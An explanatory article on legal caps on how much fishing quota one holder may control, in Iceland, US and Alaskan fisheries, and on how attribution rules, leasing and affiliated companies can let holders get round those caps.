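# Limits on how much of a shared resource one holder may control, and how contracts and affiliated companies defeat them

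## What these limits are for and why holders try to exceed them

Icelandic law allows no company to hold more than 12% of the country's total fishing quota by value. In 2021 Brim, the largest fishing company in Iceland, went over that limit after an unusual allocation of capelin, a small oily fish. According to Brim's *Annual and Sustainability Report* for 2021, the company sold quota that year to Útgerðarfélag Reykjavíkur (ÚR), which owned 34.53% of Brim, for €22.5 million.

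A limit like Iceland's is a per-holder cap, a legal limit on how much of a resource one holder may hold or use. The holder is a person or company together with everyone who counts as part of it. A fisheries authority sets the total catch for the year and divides it into quota shares, which companies can usually buy, sell and lease. The cap limits only how many of those shares one holder may have.

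Governments have put per-holder caps on fishing quota in Iceland, Denmark and the United States, on US farm subsidies and federal irrigation water, and on radio spectrum. US export rules restrict who may obtain advanced AI chips, partly based on who owns the customer, and some proposals would cap the computing power of individual AI developers. All these limits apply to a person or a company, and a new company costs little to create.

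### Who counts as the holder

An affiliate is a company tied to another by ownership or control closely enough that the law treats the two together. The attribution rule decides whose holdings count toward whose cap, and in what proportion. The consolidated fisheries act published by Iceland's parliament (Althingi, 2013) treats a company and whoever owns most of its shares or votes as "related parties" and applies the cap to their combined quota. It also treats two parties as related if one has actual control of the other in some other way.

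ÚR's 34.53% of Brim was less than a majority. It is less clear whether ÚR actually controlled Brim, because SeafoodSource's *Brim posts increased Q3 sales and profit, sells chunk of capelin quota* names Brim's chief executive, Guðmundur Kristjánsson, as ÚR's owner. Ramsden (2021) nonetheless reported in *Iceland's Brim sells capelin quota to UR for $26m* that Brim had to sell the quota to get below the ceiling.

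Whether a holder exceeds the cap can depend on the attribution rule. In January 2023 the Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023) put Brim at 11.34%, which was 0.66 percentage points below the 12% cap, and found no single company or individual above the cap. Had the Directorate added ÚR's quota to Brim's, any ÚR holding above 0.66% would have put the pair over the cap. By the end of the year, ÚR's stake in Brim had grown to 44.66%, still less than half, according to Brim's *Annual and Sustainability Report* for 2023.

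The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns, controls or profits from an asset. According to SeafoodSource, Kristjánsson was a beneficial owner on both sides of the 2021 sale. A nominee is a person or company that holds title on behalf of someone else. The term does not obviously fit ÚR, which paid for the quota and, as far as anyone has reported, bought it for itself. It comes closer to describing a case in which Danish prosecutors accused a vessel owner of using front companies. FiskerForum's *Contrasting attitudes to quota ownership limits* compares that case with Icelandic practice.

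The comparison comes from Sigurjón Thórðarson, a former member of Iceland's parliament. He complains that a large operator, which he does not name, got back under the threshold by moving quota to a second company largely owned by the same person. He calls this a trick. Brim went over the limit because capelin quota it already owned began to count toward its total, not because it bought more. The cap counts each species by its value relative to cod, and capelin's conversion factor rose from 0.00 to 0.36 when the fish returned after a period with no catch. Brim therefore had to sell quota, but this does not explain why it sold to a company belonging to its chief executive.

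### What a cap is for

Caps are usually meant to prevent market power, spread a public benefit, or limit a danger. Who should count as the holder depends on the purpose, so an attribution rule that suits one purpose can fail to serve another.

*Umsögn Samkeppniseftirlitsins* (2025), an opinion that Iceland's competition authority, Samkeppniseftirlitið, sent to parliament, reviews the market-power concerns behind the 1998 act that introduced the cap. A new vessel could get fishing rights only if a comparable one left the fleet, so a newcomer had to buy out an incumbent, and incumbents could in effect choose their competitors. Legislators thought the general rules on market dominance would not help, because those rules would matter only at a concentration far above what the legislators would accept.

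For this purpose, the holder is whoever makes the decisions. Two companies directed by the same person will bid, sell and refuse to sell as one, regardless of who receives the dividends. A pension fund like the one that owned 14.20% of Brim in 2021 adds little to anyone's market power if it leaves the managers to run the fleet. Ownership without control may still matter, though, as Samkeppniseftirlitið also warns that cross-holdings between competitors make coordination more likely even where neither controls the other.

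When a government gives away something valuable, a cap spreads the benefit by limiting how much one person can collect. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999), a report that the US Congress requested, treats fish stocks as a public resource and lists fairness in distributing the benefits among the first principles of US fisheries law. Its committee knew of no case in which the first recipients of individual quotas had paid for them. They could therefore sell at a windfall profit, while everyone who came later had to buy.

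The holder is then the beneficial owner, so partial ownership must be counted. Someone who owns 30% of each of four companies, each exactly at the cap, draws income from 120% of one cap's worth of the resource. If that person controls none of the four, a control test would attribute nothing to them. Treating a cooperative as a single holder can cause the opposite mistake. A cooperative with 200 equal members and three times the permitted quota appears to be far over the cap, yet each member benefits from only 1.5% of a cap.

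Iceland's legislators also worried that consolidation would move quota away from some coastal communities. Neither test helps much with this, because the aim is to protect towns, and a dozen independent owners could each stay far below 12% and still land all their fish in the same harbour.

When a limit is meant to contain a danger, the relevant holder is whoever can use the resource. Compute (computing power for training and running AI models) is a clear example. A developer who rents ten thousand chips can train the same model on them as one who owns them, so it matters whether US export rules cover customers who rent chips as well as those who buy them. Dividing the resource by ownership share makes little sense here, because if two firms each own half of a data centre and one of them runs it, that firm can use all of the centre's computing power.

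One cap often serves several purposes. The 1998 act was meant to keep entry open, treat operators equally and protect communities. Its drafters also feared that a few quota owners would become too powerful in relation to the state. They wanted related parties assessed as a single unit, with control defined broadly enough to cover any decisive influence. Samkeppniseftirlitið, the competition authority, says the Directorate has in practice used different criteria from its own for the same companies, so the two agencies can reach different conclusions about the same ownership ties.

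### Four components of ownership

Ownership includes at least four things that a contract can divide among different parties: title (whose name is on the register), use, income, and the power to sell or transfer.

A car lease is an everyday example of this separation. The leasing company keeps the title, while the driver has the use of the car for three years and, if she works as a taxi driver, keeps the fares. If the contract also gives her an option to buy the car at a fixed price when the lease ends, the leasing company still owns the car in the ordinary sense but can no longer freely sell it to someone else.

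Brim's sale had a similar clause. SeafoodSource reports that the company sold 5.84% of the national capelin quota and 0.2% of the saithe quota, but kept a call option (a right to buy it back) on the capelin share in case the conversion factors changed.

| Component | The leased car | The capelin quota after the 2021 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Leasing company | ÚR |
| Use | Driver | ÚR, unless it leases the quota out |
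| Income | Driver, from fares | ÚR |
| Power to sell | Leasing company, subject to the driver's option | ÚR, subject to Brim's option |

On paper, then, most of the bundle moved. Brim had to sell because capelin had begun to count toward its total, but it secured an option to get the quota back if capelin came to count for less, since it could then hold the quota without breaching the cap. Brim also paid ÚR €1.0 million in 2021 to lease quota, though its report does not give the species.

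The income column looks different if income is traced to a person instead of a company. Assuming Kristjánsson owned all of ÚR, about a third of what the capelin quota earned for Brim belonged indirectly to him before the sale. Afterwards, all of the quota's earnings did, less what ÚR had paid. For a cap meant to spread income, the sale would therefore count as an increase in concentration, even though the count by company showed a decrease.

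None of the three purposes depends on legal title itself. Market power comes from control over use and sale, a public benefit reaches people as income, and danger comes from use. Title is the easiest part of ownership to look up, but a cap based on it alone encourages contracts that transfer everything except title. Icelandic law goes somewhat further by counting quota on a vessel that a company leases for six months or more as that company's own. Samkeppniseftirlitið (2022) quoted this rule as still in force the year after Brim's sale.

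### When dividing a holding pays

A holder above the cap can sell the excess to an unrelated buyer or move it to a second entity under its influence. Dividing the holding pays when

(value per unit above the cap × excess units) > (cost of the second entity + probability of detection × penalty)

A holder that complies with the limit still gets the market price for the units it sells, so it loses only the extra amount they would have earned in its own hands. That extra amount probably grows with the holder's size. *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*, a study by the Icelandic research institute Matís, observes that only larger companies can afford the newest vessels and processing technology, and that this has accelerated consolidation. The ten largest companies held 24% of the quota in 1991 and now hold 57.7%. If Matís is right about the cause, another tonne is worth most to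 the companies nearest the cap.

Suppose the cap is 1,000 tonnes and a company holds 1,300. Each of the 300 excess tonnes earns the company €200 a year more than it would gain by selling to an unrelated buyer, or €60,000 in total. The company can keep the excess by moving it to a second company, which costs €15,000 to set up and run for the year. The regulator discovers one such arrangement in ten each year and imposes a fine of €300,000, so the expected penalty is €30,000. Dividing the holding therefore leaves the company an expected €15,000 better off. To make this unprofitable, the regulator would have to raise the fine above €450,000 or the rate of detection above 15%.

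Suppose instead that the only penalty is an order to sell the excess at the market price, which costs the holder €10,000 in fees. The expected penalty drops to €1,000 and the total cost to €16,000. Even if the order were certain to come at the end of the year, the cost would be €25,000, well below the €60,000 in extra earnings. If the order arrives on the first day but gives the holder six months to sell, the holder earns an extra €30,000, which also exceeds the €25,000 cost. A holder who is caught must return to the limit but keeps what it earned while above it. The regulator can still deter the holder by enforcing the limit faster or by raising the cost of the second company. With four months to sell instead of six, the holder would earn an extra €20,000, less than the arrangement costs.

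Iceland's procedure is somewhat like this. Once the Directorate notifies a holder of an excess, the holder has six months to get below the cap. If it can't show that it has, the excess lapses and goes to other vessels in proportion to their quota. Losing quota is a heavy penalty, but it falls only on a holder who ignores the notice. The act also provides for other penalties. The competition authority, Samkeppniseftirlitið, nevertheless considers the deterrent too weak and asked parliament in 2025 to allow fines of up to 10% of turnover. In the invented example, a company with a turnover of €5 million would face a maximum fine of €500,000. At one chance in ten, the expected fine is €50,000. Adding the €15,000 for the second company brings the total above the gain.

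That result depends on the one-in-ten chance of detection. *Eftirlit Fiskistofu*, a December 2018 review by Iceland's national audit office, Ríkisendurskoðun, found no sign that the Directorate checked related parties' combined quota against the cap. If the chance of detection is close to zero, even a large fine does little to deter holders.

The penalty term applies only if there is a breach, and there is no breach if the attribution rule does not cover the second company. The holder in the example then compares €60,000 with €15,000 and has no reason to hide anything. Brim disclosed its sale in its annual report, which lists the transaction with ÚR under dealings between related parties, a heading that comes from the rules on pricing between connected companies. But the sale could bring Brim below 12% only if the two companies were not related for the purposes of the cap.

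## What is counted: owned shares, yearly use, and the level of the limit

A quota share and the fish its owner may catch in a given year are separate assets, so the owner can lease out the year's fish and keep the share. A cap on each holder must therefore specify which of the two it counts. US fisheries differ in which they count, and some of their caps have had little effect on who catches the fish.

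### How tradable quota works

A quota share is a percentage of the total allowable catch, the weight of fish that regulators let the whole fleet take in a year. *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026), a review of US quota programmes from Vermont Law and Graduate School, gives the example of ten fishermen who each hold 10% of a fishery. If the total allowable catch is 10,000 pounds, each may catch 1,000 pounds. If it falls to 5,000 pounds the next year, each still holds 10% but may catch only 500 pounds.

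The fishery for surfclams and ocean quahogs, two clams that boats dredge off the East Coast, was the first US federal fishery with tradable quota. According to the National Research Council, regulators multiply each owner's percentage by the year's total allowed catch and issue that amount as cage tags. Each tag lets a boat land one cage of 32 bushels and expires at the end of the year. In a year with 1,000 tags, someone who owns 1% of the quota gets ten. She can use them herself or lease them to another company, and either way she gets new tags the following year. A lease lets the other company use the quota, but she keeps the title and the power to sell it.

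### What counts as an excessive share

The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries law, requires regulators to allocate fishing privileges so that nobody "acquires an excessive share", but it does not define "excessive share". Eight regional councils draw up fishery plans, which the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), a federal agency, reviews and implements.

The table compares caps in five fisheries. Spiegel and colleagues describe the Pacific and Gulf of Mexico caps. The Northeast groundfish caps come from the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Northeast Groundfish Fishery; Amendment 18* (2017), and the two clam caps come from a final rule in the Federal Register (2022).

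| Fishery | Cap on one holder | What counts toward the cap | Holders already above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific groundfish trawl, except whiting | 2.7% | Quota share owned or controlled | Had to sell the excess or risk losing it |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | 6.0203% | Quota share | None, because the cap equals the largest initial holding |
| Northeast groundfish | 5% of permits, and an average of 15.5% across stocks | Permits and the catch shares attached to them, but not leased fish | Exempt up to what they held in April 2011 |
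| Atlantic surfclam | 35% of quota, and 65% of the year's tags | Quota owned, and tags held during the year, including leased ones | None |
| Ocean quahog | 40% of quota, and 70% of the year's tags | The same | None |

The Pacific cap is by far the lowest. NMFS told Pacific Choice Seafood Company that it held more than the limit and had to sell some of its quota, and the company sued. It objected to the agency's definition of control, among other things, and argued that the cap would have been higher if NMFS had considered only market power. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the 2.7% figure because the act also allows the agency to consider small owner-operators and fishing communities. A cap meant to keep many small boats fishing can reasonably be much lower than one meant to prevent a monopoly.

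Many councils introduced caps only after some holders had built up large shares. The Gulf council avoided a conflict by setting its cap at the largest holding it had initially issued. In the Northeast, regulators used a control date. Anyone above the limit on April 7, 2011 could keep what they held that day, and fish it or lease it out, but could not transfer it. The rule took effect only in 2017, so without the control date, companies could have spent those six years buying permits and then claimed an exemption for all of them. In the end, NMFS found nobody who needed the exemption.

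### Why an ownership cap fails once holders can lease

Suppose regulators set a total catch of 1,000 tonnes and let nobody own more than 10% of the quota, so there must be at least ten owners. If there are exactly ten, and nine lease their quota for the year to the tenth, that company catches all 1,000 tonnes without breaking the cap, because it still owns only 10% of the quota. It is then the only seller of the fish and the only employer of crews.

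A use cap closes this gap by counting everything a holder uses in the year, including what it leases from others. With a use cap of 20% in the same fishery, the largest company could lease up to 100 tonnes on top of its own 100, and at least five companies would have to fish to take the whole catch.

Something like the invented case has happened in the Gulf of Mexico. Spiegel and colleagues cite an official five-year review of the Gulf's quota programmes, which found that the largest producers in every species group almost always landed more fish than a holding at the share cap would have entitled them to catch. They obtained the extra allocation from other holders. The Gulf has a yearly cap for grouper and tilefish, which the council calculated by adding up the largest permitted holdings in five subcategories. The review concluded that this cap did not constrain landings.

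Alaskan regulators instead banned most leasing in the halibut and sablefish fishery. With a few exceptions, owners can lease out quota only for vessels that process fish on board, and other owners have to be on the boat while it fishes. Where nobody can lease, a cap on ownership also limits use. But an exception for owners who used hired captains before the programme began works much like a lease. Spiegel and colleagues report that some owners ride along in luxury cabins while others do the fishing.

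### The surfclam fishery's two-part cap

The clam fishery had no cap for more than thirty years. Its council relied on antitrust law to stop anyone from accumulating too much. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the council define an excessive share. Caps took effect in December 2022.

By then, leasing had separated ownership from use. Spiegel and colleagues cite a 2009 NMFS study that found ownership of surfclam quota was only mildly concentrated, and ownership of quahog quota less so, but use of both was highly concentrated because larger companies leased quota and fished more than they owned. The council therefore adopted one cap for quota share and a higher one for tags. The tag cap is higher because a few processing plants handle most of the clams. These plants lease tags from many owners and give them to the boats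 that supply them.

The tag cap applies to a running total for the year. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Amendment 20 to the Atlantic Surfclam and Ocean Quahog Fishery Management Plan* (2022) gives an example with 1,000 tags, so the surfclam cap is 650. A company with a count of 340 transfers 50 tags to another company, and its count stays at 340. When it later acquires 50 replacements, its count rises to 390, although it holds no more tags than it did at the start. Landing clams does not reduce the count either. If it did, a company could lease 300 tags, use them, and lease 300 more, staying below 650 on any given day while landing most of the year's clams.

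The caps still allow a lot of concentration. With a 35% ownership cap, there must be at least three owners (35%, 35% and 30%). A 65% use cap guarantees only two companies fishing, and one could use almost twice as much quota as the other. A company that owns 35% of the surfclam quota can lease another 30% before it reaches the use cap.

No company was close to these levels when the council began choosing among them. According to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Atlantic Surfclam and Ocean Quahog Excessive Shares Amendment* (2019), a draft for public hearings, the largest holder of surfclam quota in 2016 and 2017 owned 28%, and the largest holder of quahog quota owned 22%. With leased tags included, the highest shares were 49% for surfclam and 41% for quahog. Both were lower under less strict ways of attributing a company's tags to its owners.

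The draft compared a wide range of caps. Some industry representatives proposed a 95% ownership cap, arguing that clam companies could not exert market power over the final product. The council thought this would differ little from having no cap. Consultants had suggested 30% for ownership and 60% for ownership and leasing combined. The only option that would have put anyone over the limit was a single 40% cap on ownership and leasing combined. Up to three holders in surfclam and four in quahog would have exceeded it if the council counted partly owned companies in full. The council chose a looser combination of caps that affected nobody.

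### How an average hides a dominant share

The Northeast groundfish fishery covers cod, haddock, flounders and other fish that live near the seabed off New England. Its main cap limits a holder's average share across all stocks with allocations to 15.5 percent. In 2017 there were 15 such stocks, so a holder's percentages could add up to 232.5 (15 × 15.5), with no separate limit on any single stock.

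In theory, someone could own 100% of one stock and still have 132.5 points left, enough for about 9.5% of each of the other 14. The separate 5% cap on permits makes this hard, because a permit carries shares in several stocks based on its vessel's past catch. NMFS calculated that the two caps together would limit one owner to about 20% of most stocks, but that an owner could get more of some, such as Georges Bank winter flounder. Three holders controlled 36% of that stock when the programme began in 2010.

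The average also gives a small stock the same weight as a large one. Suppose a fishery has two stocks, with total catches of 9,000 and 1,000 tonnes. A company that owns 30% of the large stock and 1% of the small one has an average of exactly 15.5%, but it may catch 2,710 tonnes, or 27% of the total. Iceland's cap avoids this problem by weighting each species by its value.

The cap also changes with the number of stocks, because each stock that regulators add to the allocation raises the permitted total by 15.5 points. National Fisherman's *Long awaited framework takes effect for Northeast groundfish fleet* (2026) reports that federal regulators reorganised Atlantic cod into four stocks in June 2026. If each has its own allocation, a holder's share of cod will count four times in the average.

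### Blue Harvest in New Bedford

Blue Harvest Fisheries was the best-known large holder under this cap. Bregal Partners, a Manhattan private equity firm, founded the company in 2015. In 2020, Blue Harvest paid $25 million for 12 groundfish vessels and 27 permits that had belonged to Carlos Rafael, a New Bedford fleet owner convicted of fraud. It held its permits through several limited liability companies, most with "BHF" in their names. To find how much of the catch Blue Harvest controlled, reporters from ProPublica and the New Bedford Light used corporate filings to link these companies to the parent and added up their shares.

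Blue Harvest owned an average of 12% across the groundfish stocks in the 2022 fishing year. It owned 21% of haddock, 19% of winter flounder and 16% of ocean perch, but much smaller shares of other stocks, such as 2% of one flounder, kept its average below the 15.5% limit.

The company also leased fish, which did not count toward the limit. A Blue Harvest manager told the reporters that the company leased some at the start of the year and more if it ran short of a species. The reporters could not determine how much it leased. Nearly all groundfish boats belong to sectors, groups of permit holders that pool their yearly allocation and manage it together. According to the Federal Register, sectors accounted for about 99% of landings from 2019 to 2023. The government publishes leases between sectors without naming the companies, and publishes nothing about leases within a sector.

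More than 14 million pounds of quota had moved from other sectors into Blue Harvest's two main sectors since 2018. Even if Blue Harvest had received all of it, the total would be roughly 3 million pounds a year, compared with the 46 million pounds covered by its own permits. Leases from other sectors therefore probably did not change its overall share much, though they could matter a great deal for a scarce species. These figures do not include any quota it leased from members of its own sectors.

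Reporters added together the holdings of Blue Harvest's subsidiaries and got a total 3.5 percentage points below the limit. They may have missed some permits, but nothing they found shows that the company evaded the cap. Spiegel and colleagues nevertheless present it as an example of how companies can use webs of subsidiaries to get round share caps. Blue Harvest could grow as it did because the cap was high, used an average and left out leases.

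### Caps that nobody needs to evade

Showing that a holder has evaded a cap requires adding up everything the law attributes to it and finding a total above the limit. By that standard, there is little evidence of evasion in the four East Coast and Gulf fisheries in the table. In the Northeast, the permit cap was 67 permits when the largest holder had 50, and the average cap was 232.5 points when the largest holder had 141. In the clam fishery, every holder was below both caps.

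Part of the reason may be poor information. The National Research Council noted in 1999 that it was practically impossible to tell exactly who owned clam quota. In the Gulf, one company can control several quota accounts, and regulators check the cap at the level of the lowest known entity. A holder could therefore exceed the cap unnoticed, though this does not show that anyone has.

NMFS does not consider a cap a failure if it affects nobody. It designed the Northeast limits to stop any holder from gaining power over the market, and it said that more consolidation was likely below that level. Massachusetts's marine fisheries agency and several conservation and fishing groups objected that the limits were too high and would make the fleet less diverse. Protecting diversity is a different objective that would require a lower cap. The evidence for the chosen level was also weak. An independent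 reviewer had found in 2014 that the consultants' study behind the 15.5% figure did not meet the standards of economic research.

NMFS anticipated one form of evasion. A holder may buy a permit that takes it over the average cap, as long as it leaves at least one permit unused the following year. Because such a holder could pass permits to relatives and keep control of them, the agency required anyone over the cap to transfer permits only at arm's length, to an independent buyer, and to keep no interest in them. Under a similar rule, Brim's sale of quota to its chief executive's company would clearly have been questionable.

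The caps also came too late to affect most of the consolidation. The number of vessels actively catching groundfish in New England fell from 596 in 2007 to 269 in 2015, two years before the limits took effect. Quota trading was only one cause. The decline had begun in the 1990s, and regulators had also cut the permitted catch of several species.

### Whether larger fleets cost less

Some consolidation is desirable if fewer boats can catch the same fish for less money. Before tradable quota, the clam fishery had far more vessels than it needed. The number of active surfclam boats fell from 128 in 1990 to 33 in 1997, and the National Research Council reports that efficiency rose. Industry representatives later asked for caps 15 percentage points above the largest existing holdings, so that efficient companies could keep growing. Supporters of consolidation in New England say that a company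 with its own boats and processing plants can compete better with cheap imports.

A company can also lower its own costs by shifting them to its crews, which does not reduce the total cost of catching the fish. Blue Harvest charged its crews for fuel, gear, maintenance and leased quota. One captain earned about 14 cents a pound over six trips, and his crew members about 7 cents each, when a fish like haddock typically sold for $2.28 a pound at auction. Despite its size, the company filed for bankruptcy in 2023, listing more than 2,200 creditors, though one failure is weak evidence about large fleets in general.

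A company can also run a large fleet without owning much quota. The number of surfclam boats fell by 74%, but the concentration of quota ownership barely changed, because many owners stopped fishing and leased their quota to others. A low ownership cap with a higher use cap would allow the same savings and make it harder for one company to shut out competitors by withholding quota for years at a time. For that reason, the clam council's consultants preferred companies to grow by leasing quota rather than owning it. But working boats then pay rent to owners who do not fish, and in the clam fishery much of that rent has come out of the crew's share.

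## Whose holdings are added together: ownership percentages

Suppose a company that holds 10% of a fishery's quota buys a 30% stake in a second company, which also holds 10%. If the law ignores minority stakes, the buyer still has 10%. If the law counts such stakes in proportion, the buyer has 13%, and if it counts all of the second company's quota, the buyer has 20%. Under a 12% cap, the purchase is legal only where minority stakes do not count.

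### Alaska's two rules

Federal fisheries off Alaska use both full and proportional attribution. Full attribution counts all of a company's holdings toward any owner whose stake reaches a threshold. In Alaska the threshold is 10%, so regulators call this the 10-percent rule:

total = own holdings + all holdings of every company in which the stake is at least 10%

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Regulatory Impact Review for FMP and Regulatory Amendment* (2017) explains the rule with an invented example from the Bering Sea pollock fishery. Company A's boat catches 100 tonnes. Company A also owns 30% of Company B, whose boat catches 90 tonnes, and 9% of Company C, whose boat catches 20 tonnes. The agency counts all of B's catch and none of C's, so it attributes 190 tonnes to Company A. In the real fishery, a holder and its affiliates may together catch no more than 17.5% of the pollock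 allocation and process no more than 30%.

Proportional attribution, which Alaska's regulators call the "individual and collective" rule, has no threshold:

total = own holdings + (stake × holdings) for each company

Company A would then have 128.8 tonnes: its own 100, plus 27 from B (30% of 90) and 1.8 from C (9% of 20).

Several of Alaska's programmes, including the one for halibut and sablefish, count a company's quota toward each owner in proportion to the owner's stake. The crab programme does this for catching quota, but it counts all of a company's processing quota toward any owner with a stake of 10% or more. The eCFR's *Shellfish Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone off Alaska* (2005), the online text of the federal rules as amended to July 2026, limits most boat owners to 1% of the catching quota for Bristol Bay red king crab. The cap on processing quota is 30%. The two caps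 are hard to compare because the lower one uses the more lenient counting rule.

A company that holds processing quota may own no more than 5% of the catching quota in a fishery. To apply this limit, the National Marine Fisheries Service first uses the 10-percent rule to decide whether an owner counts as a processor, then counts that owner's catching quota in proportion to ownership. Someone with a 15% stake in a processing plant is therefore subject to the 5% limit.

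Under the crab rules, two companies are also affiliates if a third party owns at least 10% of both, and a processor's total includes everything its affiliates hold. Suppose two rival processors each hold 16% of the processing quota in a fishery, and an investor buys 10% of each company. Each processor's total is then 32%, above the 30% cap, although neither has bought more quota and their managers may never have spoken.

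### Stakes held through other companies

Many owners hold their stakes through another company. The eCFR tells regulators to multiply the percentages along the chain:

indirect stake = stake in the intermediate company × that company's stake in the next one

In a sample entry on the application form for crab quota, Joe and Alice Potpuller each own 25% of a company, and Quotaholder Family Holdings owns the other 50%. Four members of the Quotaholder family each own a quarter of the holding company, so each indirectly owns 12.5% of the first company (25% of 50%).

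If the company holds processing quota, all of it counts toward each of these six people. If the holding company had six equal owners instead of four, each family member would have only 8.3%, and the percentage test would count the quota toward the holding company but no longer toward any family member.

Multiplying ownership percentages fairly measures a parent's share of income but can badly understate its control. Suppose a parent owns 51% of the first company in a chain of four, and each company owns 51% of the next. The parent's indirect stake in the last company is 6.8% (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51), well below 10%, but it can still choose the board at every level and so decide what the last company does with its quota. The crab rules therefore treat control as an alternative to ownership. A parent is affiliated with a company if it controls 10% of the voting stock or controls the company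 in some other way, even if its indirect stake is below 10%.

### Majority ownership and combined stakes

A third rule counts a company in full, but only toward an owner with a majority:

total = own holdings + all holdings of every company in which the stake is above 50%

Under a majority-ownership rule, a company's quota counts toward at most one direct owner, because only one owner can have a majority. Under the 10-percent rule, it can count in full toward as many as ten, so the holders' totals could add up to far more than the fishery's quota. Proportional attribution divides each company's quota among its owners, so it is counted only once.

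A majority rule misses two owners with 30% each who always vote together. Neither has a majority, but between them they can appoint the board. The law can close this gap by adding the stakes of linked owners before it applies the threshold:

total = holdings of all the linked owners + all holdings of every company in which their combined stake is above 50%

The hard part is deciding which owners are linked. They may have a common parent, belong to the same family, or have agreed to act together. A 50% rule written for US export controls avoids that question by adding the stakes of all owners on a restricted list, whether or not they cooperate.

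### One group of companies under four rules

The following invented group shows how far the results can differ. The parent holds quota itself and has stakes in four other companies.

| Company | Share of the fishery's quota | Parent's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 6% | – |
| Subsidiary | 1% | 80% |
| Company A | 6% | 49% |
| Company B | 4% | 24%, because the subsidiary owns 30% |
| Company C | 3% | 9% |

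The parent's chief executive personally owns another 3% of Company A and has no quota of his own. The combined-stakes rule treats him and the parent as linked. Each figure below is a percentage of the fishery's quota.

| Rule | Parent | Subsidiary | A | B | C | Total | Against a 12% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution from 10% | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 17 | Over |
| Proportional attribution | 6 | 0.8 | 2.94 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 10.97 | Under |
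| Full attribution above 50% | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Under |
| The same, with linked owners' stakes combined | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13 | Over |

The best figure for a cap meant to spread income is 10.97%, which is roughly the share of the quota whose earnings belong to the parent. For a cap meant to prevent market power, 13% is better, because the parent and its chief executive together own 52% of Company A and can run it, but nothing suggests that they run B. The 10-percent rule overstates the parent's position on either measure, and the plain majority rule understates it.

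Proportional attribution works well here partly because the parent has few majority stakes. An owner with no quota of its own that holds exactly 51% of several companies reaches a 12% cap only when those companies together hold 23.5% of the quota (12 ÷ 0.51). If it owns them through an intermediate company in which it also has 51%, they can hold 46%, so the owner could control almost half the fishery's quota while staying within the cap.

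### An exception for Alaska's village groups

Congress accepted this weakness for six nonprofit groups that represent 65 villages in western Alaska. The groups receive a share of the catch, and they invest in boats and processing companies to bring income to places with high unemployment. Under the 10-percent rule, these investments could quickly use up the groups' caps. Suppose a group holds 20% of the processing quota in a crab fishery and buys a quarter of a company that holds another 16%. Its total would be 36% under the 10-percent rule, which is above the 30% cap, but only 24% under proportional attribution.

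In 2006 Congress required proportional attribution for these groups. According to the congressional report on the law, which the National Marine Fisheries Service quotes, regulators had designed the caps mainly to stop for-profit companies and individuals from acquiring too much. In the report's example, a group that owns 77% of a company has only 77% of that company's capacity counted against its cap. Proportional attribution fits the aim of spreading income to the villages, but it would be a poor way to measure market power, since an owner with 77% runs the whole company.

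The law did not specify how to treat the groups' subsidiaries, and two agencies chose differently. The Maritime Administration, which helps enforce the pollock limits, also counts the subsidiaries' holdings in proportion. In the crab fisheries, NMFS applies the 10-percent rule to subsidiaries because it feared a wider exception would undermine some of the crab programme's rules. A village group that invests through a subsidiary can therefore get proportional treatment for pollock but not for crab processing.

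### Iceland's majority rule

Iceland has a 12% ceiling on total quota and a 5% ceiling for the coastal fleet (boats shorter than 15 metres). If one company owns less than 50% of another, the second company's quota does not count toward the first's ceiling, which Matís describes as a significant loophole. Many of the larger companies have bought stakes in one another, creating clusters of companies whose ties are not fully transparent.

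The law also treats companies as related if one actually controls the other. According to Samkeppniseftirlitið, officials have hardly applied this rule as the legislators intended. The Directorate of Fisheries and the national audit office had both said that it was hard to establish when companies were related. Competition law uses an economic definition of control based on actual influence, which makes it harder to hide control behind a particular kind of transaction.

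Both definitions of control came up in a merger case in 2022, when Síldarvinnslan, a large fishing company, was buying all the shares in another, Vísir. Iceland's Competition Authority (Samkeppniseftirlitið, 2022) had found extensive ownership, management and business links between Síldarvinnslan and two of its partners, the large fishing company Samherji and the pair of companies Gjögur and Kjálkanes. The links suggested that control of Síldarvinnslan went further than the companies had reported in earlier merger filings.

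The authority therefore assessed the merger twice, once as the companies had described it and once on the assumption that Samherji and its affiliates shared control of Síldarvinnslan. It found no grounds to intervene in either case, but noted that the merged companies might exceed the quota ceiling in both. This bears out the legislators' fear, when they introduced the ceiling, that general competition rules would allow far more concentration than they wanted.

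The Competition Authority left questions about the ceiling to the Directorate of Fisheries, which enforces it, and told the Directorate about the signs of wider control. The Authority made no final finding on who controlled Síldarvinnslan. Two months later, the Directorate found no single company or individual above 12%, but that does not settle whether Samherji and Síldarvinnslan should have counted as one holder. The case is good evidence that the attribution rule mattered, but weaker evidence that anyone broke it.

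Nobody has since mapped these ties in full. According to Samkeppniseftirlitið's *Umsögn um drög að frumvarp á samráðsgátt* (2024), an opinion on a draft bill, the authority began a survey of ownership and management links in October 2022. The ministry responsible for fisheries had agreed to pay for it, but an appeals committee ruled that an independent authority could not make such agreements with other parts of government about individual investigations. The authority dropped the survey and planned to start another, but by October 2024 it had not found the money.

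The concentration figures are also inconclusive. The twenty largest companies now hold 76.8% of the quota and the ten largest hold 57.7%, but those ten average less than 6% each, about half the 12% ceiling. Even if minority stakes counted in full, nine unconnected companies could own the whole fishery without exceeding the ceiling. Cross-ownership matters because some of the ten largest may not be independent of one another, in which case there are fewer than ten separate owners among them.

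### Attempts to change Iceland's rule

Iceland's government has tried several times to change the rule. One draft bill would have given companies until the end of the 2025/26 fishing year to get below the ceiling (Ramsden, 2020, *Icelandic groups given six years to restructure quota ownership*). In the 2020–21 session the fisheries minister introduced a bill on penalties and related parties (Alþingi, *Frumvarp til laga um breytingu á ýmsum lögum á sviði fiskveiðistjórnunar*). The preceding draft would have defined control more precisely, according to Samkeppniseftirlitið's *Umsögn Samkeppniseftirlitsins um drög að frumvarpi um breytingu á ýmsum lögum* (2021). Another draft followed in September 2024.

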